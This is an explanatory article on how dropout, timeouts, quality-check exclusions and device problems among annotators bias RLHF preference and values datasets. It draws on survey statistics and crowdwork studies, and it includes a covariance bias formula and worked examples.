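# How dropout and technical failure bias human feedback datasets

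## How human feedback is collected and when lost judgments cause bias

Human feedback consists of people's judgments of an AI system's output, such as which of two answers is better, how harmful a passage is, or whether a reply deserves a thumbs up. Developers collect these judgments in large numbers and train models on them. The people who provide them are called annotators, whether they are paid workers, volunteers or ordinary chatbot users. A preference dataset records which of two or more AI responses annotators judged better, or the scores they gave. A values dataset records what annotators consider harmful, acceptable or important.

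Human feedback datasets rarely contain every judgment their makers set out to collect. Annotators close the page halfway through, run out of time, get an error message or skip a question, and researchers discard work they distrust. The remaining judgments often lead to much the same conclusion as the full set would have, but sometimes they lead to the opposite one. The effect depends on whose judgments are missing as well as how many, and a short formula from survey statistics describes this relationship exactly.

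### From judgment to reward model

In the standard procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators compare pairs of responses, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which response people would prefer. The developer then trains the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*, observe that this procedure assumes that each person has a preference, that the task captures it, and that pooling the answers recovers the true signal when people disagree. Lost judgments undermine the third assumption even when the first two hold.

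According to Lambert's introductory book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, professional workforces produce the data behind the most popular language models. Developers usually buy this data from vendors, though some hire annotators directly or ask their own users which of two answers is better. A smaller vendor contract, worth about $500,000, might deliver weekly batches over six weeks, and buyers expect to discard a larger share of the early batches for poor quality. Developers want judgments on responses from their current family of models, so a judgment lost during the contract is hard to replace a year later.

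The annotator typically sees two responses and a scale. A five-point scale runs from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better". Some early work, including Anthropic's, used an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint and therefore no tie. The developers reduced the eight levels to A or B before training the reward model. Other projects ask for a score from 1 to 5 on each response, then pair the highest-scoring response with a lower-scoring one. A single missing score can therefore change which pair enters the dataset.

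Researchers who lack a vendor often recruit through online marketplaces. Amazon Mechanical Turk, launched in 2005, supplied human labor for research and AI projects for 21 years, according to TechRepublic's *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years* (2026). The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* quoted Amazon's notice setting the permanent closure for September 30, 2026. How the platform worked still matters because so much of the evidence on crowdwork comes from it. Amazon Mechanical Turk's *FAQs* explain that customers, known as requesters, posted small self-contained tasks, and that accepting a task started a timer. When the allotted time ran out, the platform offered the task to someone else. Workers could return a task without harming their rating. Requesters had 30 days to approve and pay for finished work or reject it.

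Prolific, a platform that supplies participants to researchers, works in a similar way but labels submissions more explicitly. Each submission is marked as reserved, active, awaiting review, approved, returned, timed out or rejected. If a participant returns the study or the researcher rejects their work, Prolific reopens their place.

### Where one judgment can vanish

In a Prolific study where each annotator compares twenty pairs of responses, a judgment on the twelfth pair can be lost before the annotator sees any of them. According to Prolific's *Submissions guide*, an algorithm by default gives some eligible participants priority over others, based on how often they take part, their acceptance rate and other data. A low-priority annotator may find the study full. Another may reserve a place and never start.

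Attrition is the loss of a participant, from any cause, between the start of the task and the final dataset. One cause is technical failure, such as when the comparison page doesn't work on the annotator's phone or the AI service that should supply the responses returns an error. Another is dropout, also called abandonment in the literature on paid crowdwork, such as when an annotator reads three pairs, finds them tedious and leaves. A third is timeout, when an annotator works slowly and exceeds the time limit. On Prolific, the annotator then loses access to the study and a new participant takes their place. The researcher's own survey software can still contain a complete set of answers from someone the platform lists as timed out. Prolific asks researchers to approve such submissions if the participant clearly acted in good faith, but it warns participants on its help page that researchers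 may also delete the data.

If an annotator skips the twelfth of twenty pairs but stays in the study, the missing judgment is a case of item nonresponse. Judgments can also be lost after the annotator answers all twenty. The annotator may withdraw consent, and the researcher may reject the work after a quality check or ask the annotator to take it back. Removal by the people who run the study is called exclusion. More data can be lost when it changes hands. Lo, Renshon and Bassan-Nygate (2023) report in *A Practical Guide to Dealing with Attrition in Political Science Experiments* that some survey vendors, including YouGov, typically give researchers only the completed responses. They advise researchers to negotiate beforehand for at least basic information on everyone who started. Finally, the developer may drop the whole comparison. Ghafouri and colleagues describe filtering or downweighting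 items on which annotators disagree strongly as part of current practice, and they object that this excludes genuinely complex cases.

Platform labels record only roughly why a participant didn't finish a task. On Prolific, "returned" covers participants whose browser crashed, who lost interest, who withdrew consent or who complied with a researcher's request. For Mechanical Turk, Amazon Web Services documented separate events for assignments that workers accepted, abandoned, returned or submitted, and for those that requesters rejected. These categories are finer in one respect, but they still describe what happened to the assignment without giving the reason.

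A judgment has to pass every stage, so its overall chance of being kept is the product of its chances at each one. Suppose there are five stages, and each keeps 98% of one group of judgments and 87% of another. The losses at any single stage would not cause alarm, but after all five, about 90% of the first group and 50% of the second remain.

### People, items and response options

When a person drops out, the dataset loses all of that person's judgments, including those on questions unrelated to the reason for leaving. When only a single answer is missing, the person stays in the dataset, and their other answers may help indicate what it would have been. Software has to distinguish between these cases. In *Dropout analysis*, Reips, Overlander and Bannert (2025) present a tool they built for online experiments that counts a participant as a dropout only if they give no further answers through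 the end of the study. Someone who skips question 12 but answers question 13 is therefore not counted as a dropout.

A response option can also be missing, which is harder to notice because it leaves no blanks in the data. An annotator who finds two responses equally good has to pick one if the scale offers no tie. Lambert notes that Arena, a public site where people compare models, does offer one. Developers who reduce a graded scale to A or B also discard the difference between strong and weak preferences. Some scales lack a "don't know" option. Ghafouri and colleagues cite survey research in which adding one dramatically shifted the distribution of answers, and they note that annotators must rate even generic greetings, on which few people have any view. In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of AI responses, they found that scores differed by at least 15 points in about 20% of the pairs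 of similar prompts they checked. Some of that inconsistency may come from real differences between the responses, so it does not measure how many annotators would have chosen "don't know", but it does suggest that a dataset with no missing answers can contain judgments that annotators did not firmly hold.

### The bias formula

Let y stand for a person's judgment, scored 1 if the person prefers response X and 0 if the person prefers response Y. Let p be that person's completion probability, the chance that the judgment reaches the final dataset. The developer wants the mean of y over the whole population. What the developer gets, in a large sample, is an average in which each person counts in proportion to p:

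completers' mean = mean(p × y) / mean(p)

Subtract the population mean and put both terms over the same denominator:

bias = [mean(p × y) − mean(p) × mean(y)] / mean(p)

The expression in square brackets is the definition of the covariance between p and y, the degree to which the two rise and fall together. Hence:

**bias = Cov(p, y) / mean(p)**

The same derivation holds for any numerical judgment, such as a harm rating from 1 to 5. It also holds for skipped items if p and y are defined for each pair of a person and an item.

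A population with two groups illustrates the formula. Group A makes up 70% of the population, and 40% of its members prefer response X. Group B makes up the other 30%, and 80% of its members prefer X. True support for X is 0.7 × 40% + 0.3 × 80% = 52%, a narrow majority. In this example, 90% of A and 50% of B complete the task, and within each group, those who stay do not differ from those who leave.

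| | Share of population | Prefer X | Complete | Share of completers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 70% | 40% | 90% | 80.8% |
| Group B | 30% | 80% | 50% | 19.2% |
| Everyone | 100% | 52% | 78% | 100% |

The mean of p × y is 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.372, and mean completion is 0.78. The covariance is 0.372 − 0.78 × 0.52 = −0.0336. Dividing by 0.78 gives a bias of −4.3 percentage points. Support for X is therefore 47.7% in the dataset instead of 52%, so a reward model trained on the majority label would learn to favor the response that most people like less.

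The entire error comes from losing the people who left, since nobody changed an opinion or answered carelessly. Those people made up 22% of the population, and 67% of them supported X, a rate that differs from the completers' by 19.6 points. Leaving them out therefore shifts the estimate by 0.22 × 19.6, or 4.3 points.

Collecting more data in the same way does not reduce the bias, because neither term of the formula depends on the number of annotators. Replacing lost annotators does not reduce it either. A researcher who asks for 1,000 completed submissions will need about 1,282 people to start, because the platform refills each empty place. If the replacements behave like the people before them, the finished file will have 1,000 rows and look complete. It will contain 808 people from group A and 192 from group B, while a faithful sample would have 700 and 300.

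### Why the dropout rate is a poor guide

If only 10% of each group finishes, 90% of the judgments are lost, but the dataset still shows 52% support for X, apart from the extra random error that comes with a smaller sample. This is because completion no longer varies with opinion, so the covariance is zero. If everyone in group A finishes but only 75% of group B does, just 7.5% of people are missing, yet support for X comes out at 49.7% and the majority flips again. A low rate of loss does offer some protection, since losing 7.5% of people can never move a percentage by more than 7.5 points. But when opinion is closely divided, a shift of a point or two can reverse the majority.

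Evidence from general population surveys suggests that the nonresponse rate alone is a poor guide to bias, though this evidence does not measure AI feedback directly. The National Research Council's *Nonresponse in Social Science Surveys* (2013) cites a compilation of 59 studies that found very little correlation between the nonresponse rate and measures of bias. It also describes a Pew Research Center comparison of two surveys, one with a response rate of 25% and the other, after far more effort, with 50%. The results were statistically indistinguishable on 77 of 84 comparisons and differed by 4 to 8 points on the other seven. A Belgian health survey had a higher response rate than either, 61.4%, but its estimate of poor health was 19% lower than that of the national census, which 96.5% of people answered. Part of that gap may come from other differences between a survey and a census. But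 sick people are also plausibly less likely to answer health surveys, which would make the chance of a response depend on what the survey is measuring.

An AI developer has to check whether the reason judgments were lost is related to what those judgments would have been. If a slow page makes impatient people quit, it will have little effect on a dataset about which poem is prettier, unless impatient people have different tastes in poetry. The same page could distort a dataset about whether long answers are better than short ones, because impatient people may prefer short answers. Since the bias depends on both the question and the people asked, a single attrition rate for a whole project cannot describe it.

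### Three kinds of missing data

The formula requires p and y for everyone, including the people whose y is missing. What an analyst can infer without these values depends on how the data were lost. The vocabulary for describing this loss goes back to Rubin's *Inference and Missing Data* (1976), which examined when an analyst may ignore the process that causes data to go missing. For likelihood-based methods, including Bayesian ones, Rubin required that the data be "missing at random" and that the parameter of the process behind the loss be distinct from the one under study. For inference from sampling distributions, Rubin required that the observed data also be "observed at random". Later writers grouped the possibilities into the three cases now in general use, which the textbook section *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* defines in plain terms.

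Judgments are missing completely at random when every judgment has the same chance of being lost. If an AI service fails on one comparison in twenty, regardless of prompt or annotator, the failures shrink the dataset without biasing its averages. This condition is hard to meet. An outage at three in the morning in New York falls in the working afternoon of annotators in Manila, and if those annotators judge differently from others, losing their judgments biases the dataset. Lo and colleagues accept that a glitch in delivering an experiment, or a smoke alarm that empties a laboratory, can cause heavy loss unrelated to the outcome, but in their experience such cases are rare.

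Judgments are missing at random when the chance of loss varies only with facts that the dataset records. Despite the name, the loss may not be random in the everyday sense. For example, a side-by-side layout might fail more often on phones. The lost judgments are still missing at random if the dataset stores each annotator's device and if, among phone users, the failures are unrelated to preference. The two-group example also qualifies if the dataset records which group each completer belonged to, along with either the same information for those who left or the two groups' true shares. The plain average is still wrong, at 47.7%, but completers in A still support X at 40% and those in B at 80%, so weighting the groups back to their true shares of 70% and 30% restores the correct figure of 52%. In a survey example from the National Research Council, women were more likely than men to answer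 a questionnaire on adult education, and adjusting by sex resolved the problem.

Judgments are missing not at random when the chance of losing a judgment depends on the judgment itself, even among people whose recorded characteristics are the same. For example, an annotator who finds a violent passage unbearable may close the page instead of rating its harm, and the missing rating would have been the highest. Weak opinions can also go missing. *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* mentions opinion polls in which people with weaker views respond less often, and an annotator who sees little difference between two responses has a similar reason to skip the comparison.

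This case is worse because reweighting the groups barely reduces the bias. Suppose groups A and B are as before, but in both groups 70% of those who prefer X finish, compared with 90% of those who prefer Y. Support for X among completers falls to 45.7%. Restoring the groups to their true sizes raises it only to 46.6%, still far from 52%, because support within the groups has also shifted, to 34% in A and 76% in B. The National Research Council reports a real example from survey research. People who do volunteer work are more likely to answer surveys than people who do not, and because this difference persists within demographic groups, the usual adjustments cannot remove the resulting overcount of volunteers.

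Which of the last two cases applies depends as much on what was recorded as on how the annotators behave. If the column that separates A from B is deleted, the original example changes category even though no one's behavior has changed. It is still true that 72% of the people who prefer X finish and 85% of the people who prefer Y do, but nothing in the records explains the gap. The completed judgments cannot show which case applies, because that would require the missing judgments. Lo and colleagues say that the analyst has to assume that the recorded facts suffice and defend that assumption with knowledge of the subject.

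Even specialists have used these terms inconsistently, as Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013) complained in *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?*. In *Clarifying missing at random and related definitions*, Mealli and Rubin (2015) separated a claim about the data from a stricter claim about the mechanism behind them, which they called "missing always at random". The stricter claim suits a developer who plans to use the same annotation page again next month.

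### Equal dropout, different people

Many studies of feedback compare conditions, for example by randomly assigning annotators to an old or a new rating page to learn whether layout changes what people prefer. If annotators leave before the two pages diverge, the result applies to a narrower population, but the two groups remain comparable. Departures after that point can bias the comparison. If the old page loses 10% of its annotators and the new one loses 30%, the study has differential attrition, which is a reason to suspect bias. The comparison can also be biased when the rates are equal.

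Two conditions in an experiment can have the same dropout rate and still keep different kinds of people. Lo and colleagues explain this with a typology from earlier work on field experiments. When a new page is compared with an old one, some people would finish with either page, some with neither, some only with the new page, and some only with the old. Each condition loses the people who would finish only with the other page. If those two types are equally common, the dropout rates match.

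Suppose 90% of group A and 50% of group B finish with the old page, perhaps because it breaks on older phones that are common in B. The new page works everywhere but opens with a long tutorial that irritates A, and 72% of A and 92% of B finish. With each page, 22% of annotators drop out. Support for X is 47.7% with the old page and 54.2% with the new one, so the researcher reports that layout shifts preferences by 6.5 points, although it changes nobody's preference. This is selective attrition, in which the people who leave differ from those who stay in a way that matters to the result, and the researcher cannot detect it by comparing dropout rates. Reips and colleagues recommend checking whether the background of those who drop out varies with the condition they were in. To do this, the researcher needs annotators to answer the background questions before they see either page.

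## People who start a task and do not finish it

Online psychology experiments with real participants have produced false effects much like the one in the rating-page example. In *The pitfall of experimenting on the web*, Zhou and Fishbach (2016) ran standard social psychology procedures on online samples, and between 30% and 50% of the participants quit. According to Sauter, Draschkow and Mack (2020), in *Building, Hosting and Recruiting*, Zhou and Fishbach also examined 88 studies by other researchers and found that 20% had a dropout rate above 30%, which the researchers who ran them did not know. Of 289 published studies that used Mechanical Turk, only six disclosed a dropout rate.

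Heavy dropout thus affected a minority of the 88 studies, but readers of the published papers could almost never tell which ones. The researchers could easily miss it too, because recruitment platforms replace participants who leave.

### False effects from people leaving

Collins's *Thinking About Eyeliner Makes You Weigh Less* describes Zhou and Fishbach's best-known demonstration, in which participants were randomly assigned to write down their feelings about either eyeliner or aftershave. Many quit once they saw the task. Random assignment should have given both groups about the same share of women at the start, but among those who stayed, women made up 43% of the eyeliner group and 30% of the aftershave group. The eyeliner group also weighed about 23 pounds less. Anyone who looked only at the finished responses could wrongly conclude that thinking about eyeliner makes people lose weight.

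Collins attributes the gap to the extra women, who weigh less on average, but this can explain only part of it. A difference of 13 points in the share of women would produce a 23-pound gap only if men outweighed women by about 177 pounds. Among American adults the difference is nearer 30 pounds, which would produce a gap of about 4 pounds. The rest must come from chance or from other differences between the people who stayed in each condition. A researcher who reweighted both groups to the same share of women would still have wrongly concluded that eyeliner reduces weight.

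The same paper reports that recalling a few happy events seemed to take considerably more effort than recalling many. A likely reason is that people who struggled to think of many happy events gave up, so those who stayed to rate the effort had found the task easy.

Those two results are unbelievable, so the error is easy to catch, but Zhou and Fishbach's third example was plausible. They asked 198 people for their position on gun control, had half of them write an explanation of it, and then asked everyone for their position again. Those who wrote explanations appeared to favor gun restrictions more, as if reflection had moderated their views. But 36% of the people in the explanation condition had quit, most of them opponents of gun control, while nobody had quit the other condition. Zhou and Fishbach knew the positions of those who quit because everyone had stated one before the writing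 began.

Dropout can change a result even when nobody changes their mind. Suppose 100 people are evenly split on gun control and 36 leave, two thirds of them opponents. Of the 64 who remain, 38 support gun control, so measured support rises from 50% to 59%. A values dataset might include a question about gun control, and annotation tasks often require a written justification for each rating. If people on one side dislike writing these justifications more than people on the other, the finished ratings will overstate support for the side that minds less.

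People who leave a study do not always differ from those who stay. *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* reports an experiment in which 113 people played a cooperation game over many days and 19 dropped out. The researchers compared each dropout's rate of cooperation with the rates of the other 94 players over the same days. Only one dropout fell in the most extreme 5% of the distribution, which is about what chance would produce. With so few dropouts, the comparison could have missed a moderate difference, but it suggests that a study can have good retention and also lose people who are similar to those who stay.

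### Pay, length, burden and early commitment

Pay has the clearest experimental support as a cause of dropout. Ritchey, Jimenez-Gomez and Podlesnik (2023), in *Effects of pay rate and instructions on attrition in crowdsourcing research*, recruited 225 people on Prolific for two learning games and a 66-question survey, which together took about half an hour. They advertised either $7.25 or $14.50 an hour. At the lower rate, with minimal instructions, 44% of participants dropped out, compared with about 23% at the higher rate. Doubling the pay multiplied the odds of finishing by an estimated 2.53, but the effect could be much weaker or stronger (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 5.77). Participants could do the survey on a later day, but 65 of the 73 who dropped out did so during the games. They also had to install software, so technical problems may have caused some of the dropout.

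Ritchey and colleagues summarize two earlier experiments on Mechanical Turk in which fewer people dropped out when pay was higher. Auer and colleagues offered between $0.50 and $2.00 for the first half of a two-part survey and varied the raise for the second half. Attrition ranged from 30% in the best-paid group to 82% in the worst-paid. Crump and colleagues lost 25% of participants in a learning task that paid $0.75 and 11% when it paid up to $4.50. Sauter and colleagues add that the higher pay in Crump's experiment made no difference to how well people learned or how many errors they made.

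The evidence on the length of a single session is thinner. The highest losses come from studies that ask people to return. *Methodological considerations for behavioral studies relying on response time outcomes* reports that attrition can exceed 75% within a week, mostly between the screening stage and the first full session. It suggests weak commitment, repetitive tasks and inadequate pay as likely causes. Ritchey and colleagues report that studies on Prolific have lost 25% of their participants after a year and about 40% after 19 months. A developer who recruits annotators from an open marketplace and wants the same people to judge next year's model should expect losses on that scale.

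Difficulty seems to drive people away more than tedium does, at least in demanding work. In *Exploring Microtask Crowdsourcing as a Means of Fault Localization* (2016), crowdworkers looked for faults in Java code. Of 106 workers who gave a reason for quitting, 69 found the task too difficult, 11 too long and 7 too boring. The researchers had already screened for skill with a programming test. Of the 1,698 people who took it, 648 passed, but only 497 of those completed at least one task. A dataset of preferences between two pieces of AI-written code could lose people in the same way, and the remaining judgments would then come from programmers who found the code easy to read.

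A small difference in burden between two conditions can unbalance them. *Data Replicada #6* (Joe and Leif, 2020), a post on the research-methods blog Data Colada, describes a replication of an experiment about scarcity. The control group wrote about three things they had done in the past week, and the other group wrote about three occasions when resources were scarce. Both tasks were short, but people were much more likely to quit in the scarcity group.

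Difficulty and tedium surprise many participants, so researchers have tried warning them and asking for a commitment at the start. Zhou and Fishbach told people what the task involved, explained how quitting harms research, asked for their worker ID and had them type "I will answer open-ended questions." Dropout from a five-minute survey fell from about 50% to about 20%. Ritchey and colleagues used similar instructions in their half-hour task, including a typed promise to complete all of it, and found no significant effect. At the lower pay rate, attrition was 36% with the instructions and 44% without them, a gap that may be due to chance. At the higher rate, the instructions made no visible difference. Ritchey and colleagues suggest that a pledge may work only for short or poorly paid tasks.

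In a follow-up with 2,101 people, Joe and Leif warned half of the participants about a tedious vowel-counting exercise, asked whether they wished to continue, and had them do the exercise before assigning anyone to a writing task. Overall attrition fell sharply, but the scarcity condition still lost many more people than the control condition. The comparison therefore remained biased, and Joe and Leif called the result inconclusive.

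Early commitment also helps a preference dataset less than it helps an experiment, because a dataset often has no experimental conditions to keep comparable. A preference dataset is meant to record what some population prefers, and someone who closes the page after reading a stern warning is missing from that record, as is someone who leaves at the tenth comparison.

### Abandonment in crowdwork

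*The Impact of Task Abandonment in Crowdsourcing* (2021) is the fullest study of dropout among paid annotators. Han, Roitero and colleagues surveyed workers about why they leave, recorded what happened in a large project where people judged whether documents were relevant to a search topic, and then varied pay, length and quality checks in a controlled test. None of the work involved AI responses, but it had much in common with preference annotation because workers read a text, placed it on a scale and explained their choice in writing.

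The survey covered 100 workers on Mechanical Turk and 100 on Figure Eight, another crowdwork platform. On a five-point scale from "almost never" to "almost always," nearly 60% of the Figure Eight workers rated how often they abandon tasks at 3 or higher, compared with just over 22% on Mechanical Turk. Most said they leave after reading the instructions or before the halfway point. However, 29% of the Figure Eight workers said they typically leave later, in some cases after doing the entire task, versus 5% on Mechanical Turk.

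Workers on the two platforms gave different reasons for leaving. Those on Mechanical Turk rated pay (4.5 out of 5) and completion time (4.4) as the strongest influences, while those on Figure Eight rated unclear tasks highest (4.0), closely followed by pay. In their own words, over 40% of workers on Figure Eight and 24% on Mechanical Turk mentioned poor instructions. Just under 11% on Figure Eight, and nobody on Mechanical Turk, mentioned language that was too difficult for them. Content had a moderate influence on both platforms, about 2.8, but the questionnaire grouped boring material with explicit and disturbing material. The results therefore don't show how often people leave because something upsets them, which is what someone building a dataset of harm ratings would most need to know.

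Han and colleagues then ran the relevance-judging project on Figure Eight, with a script in the task page that recorded each worker's actions even if the worker never submitted. Each task had one search topic and eight documents. The worker rated each document on a four-level scale and wrote a justification. After the eighth document, the software checked whether the worker had understood the topic, had spent at least 20 seconds on at least six of the documents, and had rated an obviously relevant document above an obviously irrelevant one. Workers who failed could revise their answers and had three attempts in all.

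Workers submitted 7,067 tasks and abandoned 11,563, so 62% of the tasks they began never reached the dataset. The true number of abandoned attempts was higher, because Han and colleagues did not count one if the same worker later submitted a task on the same topic. Of the 4,449 people who took part, 3,292 (74%) never submitted anything. Workers spent 616 unpaid hours on abandoned tasks and 1,693 hours on submitted ones.

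About two thirds of the abandoned tasks (7,703) ended before the worker had judged any document, nearly always just after the instructions. Another 1,705 (15%) ended partway through the first set of eight, most often after the first document. In the remaining 2,155 (19%), the worker judged all eight documents, failed the checks, and then gave up or ran out of attempts. Very few people worked through several documents and then lost interest. Workers seem to decide at the start whether the task is worth the money, and those who continue past the first document usually try to finish.

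The point at which workers abandoned the task also varied by topic. On one of the 18 topics, 74% of abandonments came straight after the instructions. On another, only 39% did, and a similar share came from workers who had failed the checks and were trying again. A single abandonment rate for the project would not show whether workers chose not to attempt a topic or gave up after failing the checks.

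In the controlled test, Han and colleagues used documents on one topic and collected 100 submissions in each of four conditions. The last column is calculated from their abandonment rates.

| Condition | Abandoned | Starts behind 100 submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Six documents for $0.30, no quality checks | 47.4% | 190 |
| Same task for $0.10 | 51.7% | 207 |
| Three documents for $0.15 | 52.2% | 209 |
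| Six documents for $0.30, with quality checks | 91.5% | 1,182 |

Cutting pay by two thirds raised abandonment by only about four percentage points, which is surprising given how much weight workers in the survey put on money. With roughly 200 starts in each condition, a difference of that size could be due to chance. Han and colleagues found that pay and length had statistically significant effects on how many times the people who left restarted the task and how far they got, but not on the percentages in the table. Both pay rates were very low, at 5 cents and less than 2 cents a document, so the test does not contradict the finding by Ritchey and colleagues that doubling a minimum wage keeps more people.

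Slightly more people dropped out of the shorter task than the longer one. Both tasks paid the same amount per document, so the total pay for the shorter one was half as much, but its instructions still took time to read. A developer who splits a long annotation task into short ones may therefore lose more people at the start of each, unless the pay also covers preparation time.

Quality checks made by far the largest difference, but Han and colleagues point out that the 92% figure includes workers who failed the checks three times. They say these cases are not intentional abandonment, because the requester is in effect rejecting poor work. Part of the rise from 47% to 92% therefore comes from workers who were excluded rather than workers who chose to leave. The published rates do not separate the excluded workers from those who saw a check coming and left, or who failed once and lost patience.

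Later studies make that separation, at least roughly. Researchers using the same definition of abandonment asked Mechanical Turk workers to judge whether public statements were true. In *Can the Crowd Judge Truthfulness?* (2021), workers were paid $1.50 to answer questions about their background, solve three short reasoning problems and rate eight statements, mostly about COVID-19. Each rating needed a web source and a justification of at least 15 words. In *The Many Dimensions of Truthfulness* (Soprano, Roitero and colleagues, 2021), workers were paid $2 to rate eleven political statements for overall truthfulness and on seven other scales. Soprano's doctoral thesis, *In Crowd Veritas* (2023), reports a larger data collection, which had the lowest completion rate of the three.

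| Study | Workers | Finished | Left | Failed the checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Can the Crowd Judge Truthfulness?* | 334 | 30% | 56% | 14% |
| Soprano and colleagues | 681 | 29% | 52% | 18% |
| Soprano | 2,742 | 11% | 75% | 14% |

The first paper reports the share that failed as 7%, but its count of 46 workers out of 334 is 14%. Repeated batches of the COVID-19 task gave similar results, with an average of 31% finishing. In all three studies far more people left than failed, which suggests that checks are not the main reason for low completion in such tasks. However, the two groups are not fully separate, because Soprano and colleagues saw a second wave of departures just after workers failed their first attempt and counted those workers as having left by choice.

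As in the search project, many of the people who left did so early. In the COVID-19 study, 115 of the 188 who left did so before judging any statements. In the study by Soprano and colleagues, 184 people answered the opening questionnaire, which asked about their politics, and then left. Both papers describe their samples as well balanced, with a few exceptions in the second, but their political breakdowns cover only the workers who finished, less than a third of those who started. The researchers also had answers from people who left, which could show whether leaving varied with political views.

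These completion rates are more relevant to preference and values datasets that researchers collect through open online recruitment than to projects that use contracted annotators. The tasks were open to anyone eligible on a marketplace, where people can easily try a task and leave. An annotator whom a vendor employs on a weekly contract probably has less freedom to do that. The rates also depend on who counts as having started. Han and colleagues included people who had opened the task but not yet clicked the start button, although fewer than 1% of abandonments happened at that stage.

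### Whether the lost work was worth keeping

Han and colleagues found strong evidence that people who abandon a task tend to do worse work than those who submit it, so a developer might welcome the attrition. They compared workers' ratings with experts' using Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Submitted tasks averaged 0.74 and abandoned tasks 0.33, and the gap appeared on every topic. Workers who went on to submit got better from the first document to the seventh, while those who went on to abandon got worse. In abandoned tasks, 40% of workers spent less than half a minute on each document, compared with 15% in submitted tasks.

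However, the figure of 0.33 describes only a minority of the abandoned tasks. Two thirds contained no judgments, so nobody knows how good the work would have been. Of the 3,860 that did, more than half came from workers who had completed a full set and failed the checks. One check required workers to rank two documents in the same order as the experts. The submitted work had passed that check, and much of the abandoned work had failed at least one, so the checks themselves account for some of the gap in expert agreement.

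A good deal of the abandoned work was also useful, which the average doesn't show. In abandoned tasks, workers' agreement exceeded 0.66 in a third of cases and 0.88 in a quarter, compared with half of cases in submitted tasks. Scores based on one or two documents are noisy, so some of these high values are luck. But the abandoned judgments were also informative when Han and colleagues combined them by majority vote and used them to rank search engines. The resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.68 with the one based on expert judgments, compared with 0.75 for submitted work. The two sets of workers disagreed mainly about the best and middling systems. Someone comparing AI models on a leaderboard would care about that part of the ranking, so the abandoned work was not interchangeable with submitted work.

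Han and colleagues identified 812 people who submitted tasks on some topics and abandoned them on others. The work they submitted was about as good as that of people who finished everything they started, and the work they abandoned was about as poor as that of people who never finished anything. Han and colleagues conclude that no workers are absolutely good or bad, only that some are not good at judging certain topics. The quality checks also affected which of these tasks were submitted, which probably exaggerates the contrast, but the same people plainly produced both good and poor work. A developer who bans everyone who has abandoned tasks would therefore lose these workers' good judgments along with their weak ones.

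In some tasks, conscientious participants may be more likely to quit than careless ones. When Joe and Leif read what participants had written in their scarcity experiment, they found that 23.4% of those who finished the scarcity task had not sensibly followed the instructions, compared with 11.1% in the control group. They suggest that honest participants give up when they cannot recall three occasions of scarcity, while dishonest ones type anything to collect the payment. The careless participants then gave erratic answers about how price relates to quality. Because there were more of them in the scarcity group, scarcity seemed to weaken people's belief that expensive products are better. Joe and Leif found no sign of this effect among participants who had followed the instructions.

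The original researchers disputed this. In their own data, the share of poor written responses did not differ significantly between the two conditions. They also argued that most people have experienced scarcity and can write about it easily, while someone inventing an experience might find the narrower topic harder. Their sample had only 149 people, though, so they could have missed a sizable difference. In Joe and Leif's larger replication, dropout left behind a worse sample. This does not prove that honest people generally leave first, but it shows why a developer has to check the work itself before assuming that dropout filters out poor responses.

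All of these comparisons assume that there is a right answer. That is reasonable for search relevance or factual accuracy, where a worker who disagrees with the experts has usually made a mistake. Even there, agreement with experts can vary with political outlook. Among workers who finished the COVID-19 task, those who called themselves very conservative matched the fact-checkers' exact rating 13% of the time, compared with 21% for both conservative and very liberal workers. A dataset of factual labels may be better without the least accurate answers. But when the question is which of two replies is more considerate, or whether a joke about religion is acceptable, disagreement with an expert shows only a difference of opinion. If workers who disagree with the experts are more likely to leave, the dataset's measured quality will rise even though it represents people's values less accurately.

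Some workers leave because they expect a requester to treat their opinion as a mistake. In the survey by Han and colleagues, nearly 32% of Figure Eight workers but only 1% of Mechanical Turk workers said that the subjective nature of a task, and doubt about how the requester would judge their accuracy, influenced their decision to abandon it. Nearly 28% on Figure Eight and just over 5% on Mechanical Turk mentioned the threat to their overall accuracy record, which affects what work they can get later. The difference suggests that the fear depends on how a platform scores its workers, and that a requester could reduce it by telling them that opinion questions have no wrong answers.

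Han and colleagues did not examine which opinions these workers held, but those who expect to be in the minority presumably worry most about being marked wrong. If 60% of annotators prefer response X and 40% prefer response Y, and this worry causes 10% of the first group and 30% of the second to leave, support for X among those who finish rises to 66%. Agreement between annotators also rises, so a developer who uses agreement as a sign of quality would conclude that the data had improved.

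## Phones, browsers and interfaces that do not work for everyone

A willing annotator may still fail to finish a task because the page works badly on their device. The usual feedback task, comparing two long AI responses, is hard to fit on a phone. A phone held upright shows perhaps 40 characters of readable text per line. Two columns would leave each response about 20 characters, so a 400-word answer would run to some 120 lines. If the designer stacks the responses instead, the annotator has to scroll back and forth to compare them. Tables and code run off the edge of the screen. Sliders have to be dragged precisely with the thumb, and the on-screen keyboard covers much of the page while the annotator types a justification.

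Such a page probably loses more people on phones than on computers, but the dropout rates below come from ordinary online surveys, whose questions are much shorter. There is less evidence from crowdwork itself. Dutta, Ruoti and colleagues (2024) surveyed 148 crowdworkers for *Exploring Crowdworkers' Perceptions, Current Practices, and Desired Practices Regarding Using Non-Workstation Devices* because few researchers had asked workers how suitable non-workstation devices are for finding and completing tasks.

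### Dropout by device

Poggio, Bosnjak and Weyandt (2015), in *Survey Participation via Mobile Devices in a Probability-based Online-Panel*, counted dropout in a German panel that answered eight online surveys in 2011 and 2012. The researchers had designed the surveys for computers, but some people opened them on other devices.

| Device | Surveys started | Dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| Computer | 5,864 | 3.3% |
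| Smartphone | 122 | 9.0% |
| Tablet | 84 | 1.2% |

Smartphone users were almost three times as likely to drop out as computer users, while tablet users did not differ significantly from computer users. The smartphone figure is based on only about 11 abandoned surveys, so the true ratio could be well above or below three. Still, because tablets also have touchscreens, the difference suggests that a small screen is more of an obstacle than a touchscreen.

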